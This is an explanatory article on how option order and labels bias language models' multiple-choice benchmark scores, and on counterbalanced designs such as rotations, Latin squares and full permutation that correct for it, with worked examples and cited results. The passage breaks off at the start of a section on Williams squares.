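# Counterbalanced experimental designs for multiple-choice evaluations of AI systems

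## How option order and labels distort a multiple-choice score

In a multiple-choice evaluation, a language model picks from a short list of answers to each question, and its score is how often it picks the correct one. The format is easy to score because a program only has to compare two letters, and developers rely on it heavily to compare models. Perhaps the best-known benchmark (a standard set of test questions) is MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, which has about 14,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects.

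The order of the options and the letters in front of them affect a model's multiple-choice score, which should depend only on what the model knows. When the same four answers are reordered, some models pick a different one often enough to move the total by several points. Evaluators can address this with counterbalancing, a method from experimental psychology in which they choose the orderings so that order effects cannot favour one answer, model or experimental condition.

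### One question in two orderings

Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, give a good example from ARC-Easy, a benchmark of school science questions. The question asks which type of energy a radiator gives off. Ok and colleagues put it to Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, in four orderings, two of which look like this:

| Position | Label | Ordering 1 | Ordering 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
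| first | A | heat (correct) | electrical |
| second | B | light | heat (correct) |
| third | C | solar | light |
| fourth | D | electrical | solar |

Phi-3-mini answered A both times, so it was right in ordering 1 and wrong in ordering 2. The other two orderings continue the same cyclic shift, and the four together make up a *rotation set*. The model answered A in those two as well, choosing "solar" in one and "light" in the other. On a benchmark that used only ordering 1, the model would be marked correct, as if it knew what radiators do.

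The *content* of an option is its text, such as "heat", wherever it appears in the list. Its *position* is its place in the list, and its *label* is the symbol attached to it, here a letter. An *ordering* is one arrangement of a question's contents over the positions. The *key* lists the position of the correct option in each question. A *call* is one query to the model, and evaluators count calls to measure the resources an evaluation uses.

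*Position bias* is a tendency to choose or avoid a position regardless of its content. Phi-3-mini, for example, may favour whichever option comes first. *Label bias* is the same tendency towards a label, so Phi-3-mini may instead favour the letter A. The radiator question cannot separate the two, because A always comes first. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) removed the letters and found that the lopsidedness shrank in most of the 20 models they tested. This suggests that labels are the larger cause, at least in models of that generation.

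An *arrangement effect* is a change in an option's appeal caused by which other options come before it or beside it. "Electrical" might look like a better answer to a reader who has not yet reached "heat". Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) provide some fairly direct evidence in *Consider, Then Choose*. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, questions with 20 options. They first had the model judge each option alone and noted the three it judged best. Then they kept those three in place, with the same letters, and reordered only the other 17. The answer changed on 15.3% of the questions, compared with 17.8% when they shuffled all 20 options. Some of those changes may not be arrangement effects, since the model can pick one of the 17 simply because it landed in a favoured position. The effect may well be smaller with four options, because there is less to rearrange.

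Option order and labels matter much less when the model is confident in its answer. In the same experiments, with Qwen3-8B judging options one at a time, a full shuffle changed only 7% of answers where the model put at least 99.9% of its probability on one option, but more than a third where its top option had less than 80%. Pouya Pezeshkpour and Estevam Hruschka had already conjectured in *Order Matters*, Megagon Labs' summary of work from 2023 and 2024, that order sensitivity requires both uncertainty among the leading options and a preference for certain positions. In their example, GPT-4 switched its answer to a common-sense question from "hen house" to "outside of the bedroom window" when they reordered the options. Even on a benchmark where GPT-4 scored above 90%, its best and worst results differed by 13.1 points. That gap is an extreme measure because it uses the best and worst ordering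 for each question separately.

### Two ways to read the answer

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a short piece of text) that could come next. An evaluator with access to these probabilities can end the prompt with "Answer:", compare the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D, and take the most probable letter as the model's choice. A single call gives both the choice and its margin over the other options. In ordering 2 of the radiator question, Phi-3-mini gave 0.56 to A ("electrical") and 0.44 to B ("heat"), so the correct answer received substantial probability even though it wasn't the model's choice. However, this method records a letter even when the model would otherwise have refused or written a paragraph.

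The alternative is to let the model write and have a program search the text for its answer. Evaluators have to do this when the model reasons before it answers, or when a commercial service doesn't provide the probabilities, as with gpt-3.5-turbo when Zheng and colleagues tested it. Ok and colleagues, for example, search for the last explicit statement of the form "The answer is B". If there is none, they take the last standalone letter, and if there isn't one, they drop the question for that model.

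When models generate text, developers often allow some randomness in the choice of each token, controlled by a setting called temperature, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. A change of answer after reordering may therefore be due to this randomness alone. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, checked for this with Grok 4. The model's score on one small dataset varied a great deal when the team shuffled the options, so they reran it several times in an unchanged order and concluded that reordering had the larger effect. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness where the service allows it.

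### Counterbalancing and shuffling once

The common precaution is to put each question's options in one random order and have the model answer once. On a long test, the correct option then appears about equally often in each position. *Medmarks* ran most of its multiple-choice sets three times, once in the original order and twice shuffled, and looked at the spread of the scores.

Shuffling the options once balances the positions of the correct answers only on average. One shuffle of 100 questions may, by chance, put 30 correct options at A and 20 at D. Each question also appears in only one order, so the results cannot show that Phi-3-mini would have chosen A on the radiator question whichever option was listed there.

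Counterbalancing assigns the position of the correct option systematically instead of leaving it to chance. The version that needs the fewest calls still asks each question once, but arranges the options so that the correct one appears in each of the four positions for exactly a quarter of the questions. A fuller version balances positions within each question. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a study of how well models report their own certainty, asks every test question in four orderings. It starts with a random ordering and rotates it one place at a time, so that the correct option appears once in each position. Using four orderings takes four times as many calls. This study makes twenty times as many because it also samples five answers per ordering, to separate the effect of order from the randomness of generation.

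### The answer-moving experiment

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues used an "answer-moving attack" to measure how large the distortion can get. They moved the correct option of every MMLU question to A and scored the models, then did the same for B, C and D. The questions and options stayed the same, so a model unaffected by option order would have scored the same all four times.

None of the six models in their main comparison kept the same score when the correct options were moved. Llama-30B, an open model from Meta, scored 53.1% in the original order, 68.2% with every correct option at A and 41.2% with every correct option at D. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo scored well above llama-30B in the original order, at 67.2%, but below it with every correct option at A, at 65.3%. The instruction-tuned version of Falcon-40B scored higher with every correct option at D (69.1%) than at A (38.3%).

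The *placement range* is the gap between the highest and lowest of these accuracies. It is 27.0 points for llama-30B, 30.8 for the Falcon model and 13.3 for gpt-3.5-turbo. Because the models favour different letters, no single placement of the correct answers would be fair to all of them.

Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, shuffled MMLU's answer options for ten open models and counted the questions that each model got right both before and after. Instruction-tuned Llama-3-70B fell from 80.3% to 75.3%, and Gemma-7B from 51.7% to 38.0%. These drops overstate the effect of reordering, because a score that requires two correct answers can never exceed the original and will nearly always be lower. Their more useful observation for designing an evaluation is that over 95% of MMLU questions list their options in a logical order, such as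 numbers from small to large, which shuffling disrupts. Test designers recommend logical order for human examinees because a jumbled list can confuse weaker students. The same may hold for models, in which case a reordered test is also slightly harder.

### What recent models do

The models in the answer-moving experiment are long out of date. In October 2026, Li, Li and colleagues, in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with eight newer models: five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 (1.7 to 235 billion parameters), DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek-V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They ran all 14,042 MMLU questions with the correct option at each of the four letters, for a total of 56,168 calls per model for each prompting condition. They set the temperature to zero and used a program to compare the generated label with the correct one.

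There were four prompting conditions. "Zero-shot" means that the prompt holds only the test question, and "five-shot" that five solved example questions come first. In both cases the model either answers directly or reasons before answering, which researchers call chain of thought; without examples, the phrase "Let's think step by step" was enough to set it off. The placement ranges, in percentage points, with the models' optional thinking modes switched off:

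| Model | Zero-shot, direct | Five-shot, direct | Zero-shot, chain of thought | Five-shot, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
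| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have much less position bias, but the results clearly support this only for the very smallest model. Qwen3-235B has almost twice the zero-shot range of Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 has five times the range of its smaller predecessor. Skipping counterbalancing because a model is large is therefore risky.

Including example questions in the prompt can make position bias much worse. Five examples raised Qwen3-1.7B's placement range from 15.3 to 56.9 points, with the whole drop in score occurring between A and B. They also raised the range for Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.2, but lowered it slightly in other cases. Li and colleagues suspect that the examples themselves are the cause, because their correct answers may not be spread evenly across the letters. The size of position bias here therefore depends on the prompt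 as well as the model. A difference in the size of the bias between questions, contents or conditions is called an *interaction*. Because of it, a placement range measured under one prompt is a poor guide to the range under another.

Chain of thought mostly helps. Adding the step-by-step phrase narrowed the range in six of the eight models, to 5.1 points even for Qwen3-1.7B. The range stayed the same for GPT-5.2 and rose for DeepSeek-V3.2, and GPT-5.2 with five worked examples reached 8.1, the worst figure in its column. These results are more encouraging than those from 2023, when Zheng and colleagues found that chain of thought barely evened out gpt-3.5-turbo's accuracy across the letters. But accuracy and steadiness don't always improve together. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) reports that reasoning raised a Qwen model's accuracy on a science benchmark but worsened the imbalance between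 positions, while a GPT model became steadier on MMLU with no clear gain in accuracy.

Li and colleagues describe thinking models, which by default write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, as "nearly immune" to this bias, but the finding rests on two DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-V3.2 became more even across the letters in thinking mode. DeepSeek-V4 was already close to even with the step-by-step phrase, so it had little room to improve, and its accuracy dropped. The result is plausible, but this is too little evidence to extend it to every model that reasons at length.

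The bias is often larger in languages other than English. Li and colleagues used a translated version of MMLU with 1,425 questions per language and the step-by-step phrase. GPT-5.2's range was 3.6 points in English, 4.1 in Spanish, 6.0 in Arabic and Japanese, and 20.8 in Chinese. Qwen3-32B's range was 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic, while DeepSeek-V4's was at most 3.4 in all five languages. Small values deserve some caution because chance alone produces a range above zero. With 1,425 questions, an accuracy near 80% and independent errors at the four positions, a model without any bias would show a range of about two points.

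At least one model newer than these eight is still sensitive to order. Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on quick decisions without written reasoning. Shuffling the options changed 13.2% of its answers on average across five benchmarks, and 27.7% on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options. The model gave identical answers when they sent the same request again, so randomness does not explain the changes. These figures are *flip rates*, the percentage of answers that changed. They can't be converted into a placement range, because changes in opposite directions can cancel in the total.

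### How far an uneven key can move the score

Published benchmarks may have somewhat uneven answer keys, but none puts every correct answer at A, so a placement range of 56.9 points does not mean that a published score is off by that much. A short derivation gives an upper limit on the error that a somewhat uneven key can cause.

Let K be the number of options, w_r the share of questions whose correct option stands at position r, and a_r the model's accuracy when every correct option stands there. Suppose that the questions keyed to one position are on the whole no different from those keyed to another. Then the expected score is the average of the a_r weighted by the key, and a perfectly even key would give their plain average:

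score with this key = Σ w_r · a_r

score with an even key = Σ (1/K) · a_r

error = Σ (w_r − 1/K) · a_r

Some positions hold more than their fair share of correct options and others hold less. The shares add up to 1, so the total surplus equals the total shortfall. Call this amount t; it is half the sum of |w_r − 1/K| over all positions. The error is then t times the difference between two averages, the accuracy at the surplus positions and the accuracy at the shortfall positions, each weighted by how far those positions are off. Neither average can lie above the highest a_r or below the lowest, so their difference cannot exceed the placement range. Hence:

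|error| ≤ t × placement range

For example, a four-option test might have 30%, 27%, 23% and 20% of its correct answers at A, B, C and D. These shares differ from 25% by +5, +2, −2 and −5 points, and half the sum of the sizes of these differences is 7 points, so t = 0.07. For GPT-5.2 under zero-shot prompting, which has a range of 3.6 points, the error is at most 0.25 points, which few people would care about. For Qwen3-1.7B under five-shot prompting, which has a range of 56.9 points, the error is at most 4.0 points.

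Comparisons between models are more fragile than single scores, because two models can have opposite biases, and the errors then add. Of the models in the 2023 experiment, llama-30B would lead the instruction-tuned Falcon-40B by 2.9 points under an even key. Its lead would grow to 6.2 points under the 30/27/23/20 key, but with the key reversed to 20/23/27/30, the Falcon model would lead by 0.4 points. Using the same key for both models does not prevent these shifts.

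Keys that uneven are not unusual, and in short tests they can arise by chance. Shuffling the options once gives an average t of about 0.07 for 100 four-option questions, but only about 0.006 for all of MMLU. Tests written by language models can also have uneven keys. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) examined multiple-choice questions generated by ten language models and found the correct answers unevenly placed throughout. In mathematics, most models tended to put them at A. Larger models often placed them less evenly. An evaluator can compute t from the key in a minute, before making any model calls.

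The limit covers only systematic error. In a short test, which questions have their correct option in a favoured position also depends on chance, and that adds noise even when the key is perfectly even. An even key also doesn't help with any single question. When t is zero, Phi-3-mini still gets the radiator question right if "heat" is at A, and wrong in the other three rotations.

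## Rotations, Latin squares and full permutation: what each removes

A question with K options has K! possible orderings (K factorial, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to K), and a counterbalanced design uses some or all of them. Using more orderings removes more kinds of order effect but requires more model calls. The table lists the basic designs from fewest calls to most, with the number of calls one model would need for all 14,042 MMLU questions.

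| Design | Calls per question | Calls for MMLU | What it balances exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random ordering | 1 | 14,042 | nothing (positions are even only on average) |
| One ordering, balanced key | 1 | 14,042 | the position of the correct option, across the test |
| Rotation set | K | 56,168 | the position of every content, within each question |
| Another Latin-square set | K | 56,168 | the same |
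| Full permutation | K! | 337,008 | positions and all arrangements, within each question |

### One call per question

A single random ordering does not change the model's bias. When Zheng and colleagues shuffled the options in their benchmarks, the variation in accuracy across option letters did not change consistently.

Balancing the key removes the unevenness that shuffling leaves by chance, and it requires no extra model queries. The evaluator puts the questions in random order, places the correct option first, second, third and fourth in turn, and fills the remaining positions with the wrong options at random. If the test mixes questions with different numbers of options, or if the scores for separate subjects matter, the evaluator has to balance each group separately. The shortfall t in the error limit for uneven keys is zero when the key is balanced.

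An even answer key also makes the model's choices easier to interpret. Zheng and colleagues drew 1,000 MMLU questions with 250 correct answers at each letter, so the key cannot explain why llama-30B chose A for 34.6% of them and D for 15.8%.

Neither design balances the wrong options within a question. A tempting distractor may be in the favoured position, and the model then misses a question it would have got right in another order.

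### K calls per question

A rotation set, like the four orderings of the radiator question, puts each content in each position once. In the table below, A, B, C and D name the four contents, and each row lists them from first position to last. The labels printed in front of the positions do not move.

| | Rotation set | Another Latin-square set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering 1 | A B C D | A B C D |
| Ordering 2 | D A B C | B A D C |
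| Ordering 3 | C D A B | C D A B |
| Ordering 4 | B C D A | D C B A |

Both columns are *Latin-square sets*, meaning sets of K orderings in which every content appears exactly once in every position. They are named after the Latin square, a grid in which no symbol repeats in any row or column. More generally, a set of orderings is *position-balanced* if every content appears equally often in every position. The number of orderings in such a set must be a multiple of K, so balancing a single question takes at least K calls.

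The number of Latin-square sets to choose from grows much faster than their cost:

| Options (K) | Orderings in a Latin-square set | Different Latin-square sets | Orderings in full permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 5 | 1,344 | 120 |
| 10 | 10 | about 2.8 × 10³⁰ | 3,628,800 |

With two or three options, every Latin-square set is a rotation set. With four options, only six of the 24 Latin-square sets are rotation sets, one for each circular order of the contents. Most evaluators use rotations because they are simple to program, and the choice of set seems to matter little when averaging a model's probabilities. Zheng and colleagues tried several Latin-square sets on MMLU and ARC and saw no remarkable differences between them.

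Rotation sets are small enough to use in practice. Huang, Long and colleagues (2026) rotated the correct option through the positions in *SciHorizon-Gene*, a benchmark of questions about human genes. Their 2,710 sampled questions required 9,010 calls per model, or about 243,000 for the 27 models they tested. The average was only 3.3 calls per question, presumably because some questions are open-ended and need no rotation.

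A rotation set does not balance which contents appear next to each other. In the rotation set above, B comes directly after A in three of the four orderings. Averaging therefore does not remove an arrangement effect between the two, unless the evaluator uses a Williams square (a Latin-square set that also balances neighbours) or a larger pair-balanced set. Rotation also moves a content's position and label together, so it balances position bias and label bias without separating them.

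### Full permutation

Full permutation presents the K option contents in every possible order once. Each content therefore appears equally often in every position and in every arrangement with the others, so no order effect can favour one content over another when results are averaged over all orderings. Full permutation does not show how the model would answer with different distractors, because the same K contents appear throughout.

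Full permutation is practical for three options, which need six calls per question, and barely practical for four, which need 24. At ten options, the most that MMLU-Pro uses, one question would need more than 3.6 million calls.

### Sets in use that fall between these designs

Several published evaluations use sets outside this list, and some are less balanced than they look.

The design that needs the fewest runs is the original ordering plus its reversal, one of the sets that *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) compares. With two options, this is full permutation. With four, content A appears only first or last, and content B only second or third. Averaging over the two orderings cancels a preference that changes steadily from the first position to the last, because the outer two positions together are favored as much as the inner two, but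 it does not reduce a preference for the outer positions over the inner ones. Ok and colleagues estimated the letter preferences of open models on four-option benchmarks and found that, on average, about half of a preference's size is of the kind that reversal does not remove.

*ZenGen* (2026), a project on social reasoning in language models, asks each question five times, once in each of its four rotations and once in a further random shuffle. The fifth ordering breaks the balance, because the correct option appears in one position twice and in the others once. This does little harm, since the repeated position varies from question to question and the extra ordering has only a fifth of the weight. But the fifth ordering would be more useful as a separate check on how consistent the answers are outside the rotation set.

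With many options, even K calls may be too many. *Maya a1* (2026) rotates questions with up to five options, but for those with 12 it draws six random orderings and reuses them for every question and model. All models therefore receive identical prompts, which helps when comparing them. But six orderings cannot balance 12 positions, and because every question uses the same six, any imbalance repeats instead of averaging out over the test. Drawing six new orderings for each question, and using those same six for every model, would keep prompts identical across models and let the imbalances average out.

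A larger balanced set comes from *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), which studies language models that grade answers by choosing a score from a list. For five possible scores, it uses the five rotations of 1-2-3-4-5 and the five rotations of 5-4-3-2-1. Each score appears twice in every position. Because the set includes the reversal of every ordering, for any pair of scores, each comes before the other in half of the orderings. This requires twice as many calls as a rotation set and a twelfth as many as full permutation.

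### A bias that adds to probabilities

How position bias acts determines whether averaging over a balanced set cancels it completely. The simplest assumption is that a position adds a fixed amount of probability to whichever option is placed there. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) proves that rotation cancels a bias of this form exactly. The guarantee matters because the paper treats a model's option probabilities as its beliefs. In one test, the model sees a series of coin flips and predicts the next one. If heads were option A, a bias towards A would look like a belief that heads was more likely.

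Let p_i be the probability that the model would choose content i without position bias, and let δ_r be the amount that position r adds to that probability (negative for disfavoured positions). The model then chooses content i with probability p_i + δ_r when it is at position r.

The offsets δ_r must sum to zero because, in any one ordering, the K observed probabilities sum to 1 and so do the K values p_i.

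Now take a position-balanced set of m orderings. Content i stands at each position m/K times, so its average probability over the set is

(1/m) · Σ (m/K) · (p_i + δ_r) = p_i + (1/K) · Σ δ_r = p_i

where the sums run over the K positions. Samanta and colleagues state the result for rotations, but the proof uses nothing except position balance. It therefore holds for every Latin-square set and for full permutation, and under this assumption five calls do the work of 120.

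The same data also give the size of the bias. The average probability at position r, over all the orderings, is 1/K + δ_r, so subtracting 1/K leaves the offset δ_r. With four options, if the first position receives an average probability of 0.31, its offset is 0.31 − 0.25 = +0.06.

The assumption cannot be quite right, however, because probabilities have to stay between 0 and 1. On the radiator question from ARC-Easy, Phi-3-mini's probabilities in ordering 2 were 0.56 for "electrical" in first position, 0.44 for "heat" in second and practically nothing for "light" in third. In another ordering, "heat" stood third and received 0.44. The assumption gives both contents the same offset in third position, so p must be 0.44 higher for "heat" than for "light". But "light" received 0.68 when it stood first, so "heat" would have to receive a probability of 1.12 in that position.

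### A bias that multiplies odds

A more natural assumption for language models is that an option's position multiplies the odds that the model chooses its content. Zheng and colleagues build on this form, in which the observed probability of an option is proportional to a factor for its letter and position times a factor for its content.

Suppose a question has two options and the model's odds for the correct one, based on content alone, are 4:1, a probability of 0.80. Suppose also that placing an option first multiplies its odds by 3. When the correct option is first, its odds are 12:1 and its probability is 12/13 = 0.923. When it is second, the wrong option benefits instead, so the correct option's odds are 4:3 and its probability is 4/7 = 0.571. The mean of the two probabilities is 0.747, which is still below 0.80, so balancing removes most of the distortion but not all of it.

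Averaging log-odds recovers the right value. The logarithm turns the factor of 3 into an amount that one order adds and the other subtracts, so it cancels:

½ · (log 12 + log 4/3) = ½ · log 16 = log 4

Odds of 4:1 are the original 0.80.

The same method works for any number K of options. Let c_i be the probability of content i without bias and b_r the bias factor of position r. When content i is in position r, its observed probability is c_i · b_r / Z, where Z makes the K probabilities in that ordering add up to 1. The logarithm of this probability is log c_i + log b_r − log Z. Over a position-balanced set, every content appears in every position equally often, so the average of log b_r is the same for all contents. The average of log Z is also the same, because all contents share the same orderings. The averaged logarithms therefore differ between contents only through log c_i. Exponentiating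 them and rescaling to add up to 1 gives back the c_i exactly.

With two options, as in the example, the plain mean is always closer to 0.5 than the true value is. Zheng and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they averaged probabilities over rotations, as the combined distributions were noticeably flatter than the single ones. They attribute the flattening to a kind of pooling of different experts, but the arithmetic alone would produce some of it.

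Averaging logarithms requires access to the model's probabilities and is very sensitive to tiny values, since a single ordering in which an option receives a probability of 0.000001 can outweigh all the others. It is also exact only if the factor for each position is the same for every option, which is a strong assumption. The plain mean is good enough if the evaluator cares only about which of two options has the higher probability, because it never ranks the wrong one higher under this kind of bias. If the probabilities themselves are the result, as in *BayesBench*, the difference between 0.747 and 0.80 matters.

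### Accuracy on a balanced test

Accuracy depends only on which option the model chooses, not on how close the choice was, so errors in opposite directions do not cancel the way they do with probabilities. In the table, the factor of 3 for the first position stays fixed, and the odds that the model gives the correct option on content alone vary.

| Odds from content | Probability when first | Probability when second | Plain mean | From averaged log-odds | Accuracy over both orders |
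|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:1 | 0.923 | 0.571 | 0.747 | 0.800 | 100% |
| 2:1 | 0.857 | 0.400 | 0.629 | 0.667 | 50% |
| 1:2 | 0.600 | 0.143 | 0.371 | 0.333 | 50% |

The model prefers the correct answer by 2:1, yet it picks the wrong answer whenever that answer is listed first. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, while an unbiased model with the same knowledge would score 100%. Counterbalancing has not restored the accuracy lost to the bias.

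Balancing does make the comparison between models fair. For example, two models might both have 2:1 odds in favor of the correct option on every question before position bias, which triples the odds of the first option for one model and of the second option for the other. If the correct option always came first, the first model would score 100% and the second 0%. On a balanced test, both score 50%.

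The bias can also help. At 1:2 the model leans towards the wrong answer and would score nothing without the bias, but with it the model gets half the credit. The bias lowers the model's total only if questions like the 2:1 case outnumber those like the 1:2 case, which seems likely for any model that is right more often than wrong when it is unsure.

Results from 2023 suggest that the loss is real. On MMLU, llama-30B scored 53.4% and the instruction-tuned Falcon-40B 50.5%, averaged over the four placements of the correct option. When Zheng and colleagues instead averaged each model's probabilities over the rotations and took the most probable content as its single answer, the scores rose to 57.2% and 53.7%. Part of that gain may come from pooling four calls, which can help even without position bias.

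The radiator question shows the same thing on a small scale. Phi-3-mini's accuracy over the four rotations is 25%, and a vote would end in a four-way tie. Yet "heat" received probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32 in the three orderings where it lost, while each other option scored well only when it was listed first. Averaging the probabilities puts "heat" clearly ahead. The evaluator therefore has to decide whether to report how often the model is right when asked once, in an arbitrary order, or how often it would be right if someone asked in every rotation and combined the answers.

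*Rotation Is Not Enough* (2026) makes a similar point about language models that rank or grade other systems, arguing that averaging over orderings averages a model's preferences without correcting them. With only two options, this can make a strong bias look like indifference. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models 18 dilemmas in which either choice was defensible. They collected 40 answers per dilemma from each model, half in each order, and computed how often the model chose a given side. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times. Since B stood for opposite sides in the two orders, the balanced result was exactly 0.50, the same as for a model that judged the two sides equal. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options changed places, and its result was 0.93.

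Opus 4.8 mostly gave the same letter in both orders on 11 of the 18 dilemmas, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so on all 18. An indifferent model would appear to do so on about a third of them by chance. When Won and colleagues let both models reason, the proportion fell to 22%. They conclude only that the earlier answers measured a preference for letters, not that the later ones are the models' true values. They could see this preference because they kept the answers for each order separate. The balanced average alone could not have revealed it.

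### Rotations against random sets and all 24 orderings

Ok and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of ordering sets. They tested eight open models on questions from four benchmarks, using all 24 orderings of each question: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a short text) and a five-subject part of MMLU. They took the most probable letter as the answer. Because they stored all 24 answers, they could work out what any smaller set of orderings would have shown. A question counts towards the flip rate here if its answer changes at least once within the set.

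| Orderings | Mean flip rate | Rank correlation with the rotation set |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation set (4) | 0.377 | – |
| Random set (4) | 0.357 | 0.999 |
| Full permutation (24) | 0.472 | 0.997 |

The rank correlation measures how similarly the sets rank the model and benchmark pairs from least to most sensitive, and a value of 1 means the rankings are identical. Four orderings are therefore practically as good as 24 for finding out which models are more sensitive than others.

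Full permutation must find at least as many flips as a rotation set, because it includes those rotations and each extra ordering is another chance for the answer to change. Here it found changes in a further 9.5% of all questions. Flip rates from different numbers of orderings are therefore not comparable, and a rate of 0.47 over 24 orderings does not show that a model is less stable than one with a rate of 0.38 over four.

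Four rotations produced a higher flip rate than expected from four random orderings in every model and benchmark pair, by two percentage points on average. This is probably because rotation puts each answer option in every position, whereas a random set may leave an option in the same position two or three times and so miss a flip.

Rotation sets also give results typical of balanced sets. For four options, twelve Latin-square sets contain no ordering together with its reversal, and six of these are rotation sets that start from different orders. The rotation set of the original order had a flip rate of 37.7%, and the other eleven sets ranged from 37.5% to 38.7%. Its placement range was 14.8 points, compared with 14.6 to 15.2 for the others.

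This agreement holds for totals but not for single questions. Of the questions whose answer was stable over the rotation set, 10.5% on average changed on another of the twelve sets, and about 15% changed somewhere among the 24 orderings. When Ok and colleagues looked at correctness alone, for six of the models, the rotation set caught 76.9% of the questions on which some reordering changed whether the answer was right. *Rotation Is Not Enough* describes the general problem that a check for order effects misses those that appear only in orderings it does not use. Four matching answers are therefore not proof for an evaluator who wants to pick out questions that a model reliably knows.

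These figures come from open models no newer than Qwen3, answering with a single letter and no reasoning. Flips are harder to interpret on commercial models because their answers can also change at random. Ok and colleagues gave three OpenAI models the MMLU questions in the four rotations, then sent the original ordering a second time. Each comparison in the table is between two calls.

| Model | Answer changed on repeating the same ordering | Answer changed on using another rotation |
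|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Reordering was distinguishable from repetition only for GPT-6 Luna. Huang, Teng and colleagues, by contrast, got identical answers from GPT-6 Luna when they repeated a request, so the two teams' prompts or settings must have differed in a way that affected the results. A rotation set alone cannot separate the effect of order from randomness, so the design also needs at least one repeated ordering, which takes few requests compared with the rest of the design.

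### Majority votes over four and 24 orderings

One comparison seems to clearly favour full permutation. In *Hearing the Order*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six models that answer questions about audio recordings. They used two four-option benchmarks, MMAU and MMAR, and a version of each with the questions and options read aloud. For each question, they took one majority vote over the four rotations and another over all 24 orderings.

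The rotation vote was more accurate than a single call in the original order in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, by 2.7 points on average. The full vote was more accurate than the rotation vote in 22 of the 24, by a further 1.5 points on average. On MMAR, for example, Phi-4-Multimodal scored 43.2% with a single call, 48.6% with the rotation vote and 51.5% with the full vote. Lin and colleagues conclude that full permutation gives the most reliable estimate of what a model can do.

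The results show that a vote over 24 orderings is usually more accurate than a vote over four, but not that rotation leaves more position bias in the score, because both the set of orderings and the number of votes changed. More votes can improve accuracy by themselves. Suppose a model's answers to a question are split between two contents, and it chooses the correct one in 14 of the 24 orderings. The full vote always picks the correct content. But the 24 orderings divide into six rotation sets of four, and a majority within a set takes at least three votes, so the correct content can win at most four of the sets and must tie or lose in the rest.

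Full permutation does much less well on the same experiment's measure of bias. Lin and colleagues measured how much accuracy varied with the letter that held the correct option in the original test, relative to average accuracy. This variation was smaller with the full vote than with the rotation vote in only 15 of the 24 combinations. For Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash on MMAU, it rose from 0.024 in the original order to 0.035 with the rotation vote and 0.037 with the full vote.

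Position bias can hardly explain that rise, because a vote over all 24 orderings gives the same answer, apart from ties, wherever the benchmark originally put the correct option. Any remaining variation must come from chance or from the questions themselves, if those keyed to D happen to be harder than those keyed to A. Such variation is especially likely on MMAU because its key is very uneven, with 38.3% of the 933 correct options at A and 12.6% at D. Lin and colleagues warn that the measure may not work well on such a key.

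The key also matters when MMAU is run in its original order. Its shortfall t is 0.16, more than twice that of the 30/27/23/20 key, so every ten points of placement range can move a model's score by up to 1.6 points. Gemini-2.0-Flash led Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni-7B by 0.2 points in the original order, but trailed it by 0.8 with the rotation vote and by 2.4 with the full vote. Part of that reversal may arise because the models gain different amounts from voting, since moving from the rotation vote to the full vote added 2.0 points for the Qwen model and only 0.4 for Gemini.

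The stored answers could show how much of the benefit comes from the number of votes. An analyst would split the 24 orderings into their six rotation sets, take a vote in each, and compare the average accuracy of those votes with that of votes over random sets of four orderings. If the two matched, the gain from full permutation would come mainly from having more votes, and a rotation set would be as good as any other way to use four calls. The average accuracy over each set without voting would show whether the choice of orderings changes the score.

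## Balancing neighbours and pairs of options

Rotating the options never changes their circular order, so in the four rotations of ABCD, A comes directly before B three times but never directly before C. A also comes somewhere before B in three orderings, before C in two and before D in one.

In the radiator question, "electrical" comes directly before "heat" in three of the four rotations, and Phi-3-mini was wrong in exactly those three. An evaluator who recorded only whether each answer was right or wrong couldn't tell whether the model missed "heat" because it wasn't first or because "electrical" came just before it. In this case, the options the model chose show that the cause was position, since it always picked the one listed first.

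When an option affects the one after it, the average over a set of rotations depends on the circular order that the evaluator happened to start from. Suppose that a tempting option A lowers B's probability by 0.10 whenever it comes directly before B. B's average probability then falls by 0.075 over the rotations of ABCD, but does not change over the rotations of ACBD, in which A never comes directly before B. Over all 24 orderings, it falls by 0.025.

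### Williams squares

A *Williams square* is a Latin-square set in which every content comes directly before every other content equally often. Here is one for four options:

| Ordering | Contents, first to last | Neighbouring pairs |
|---|---|---|
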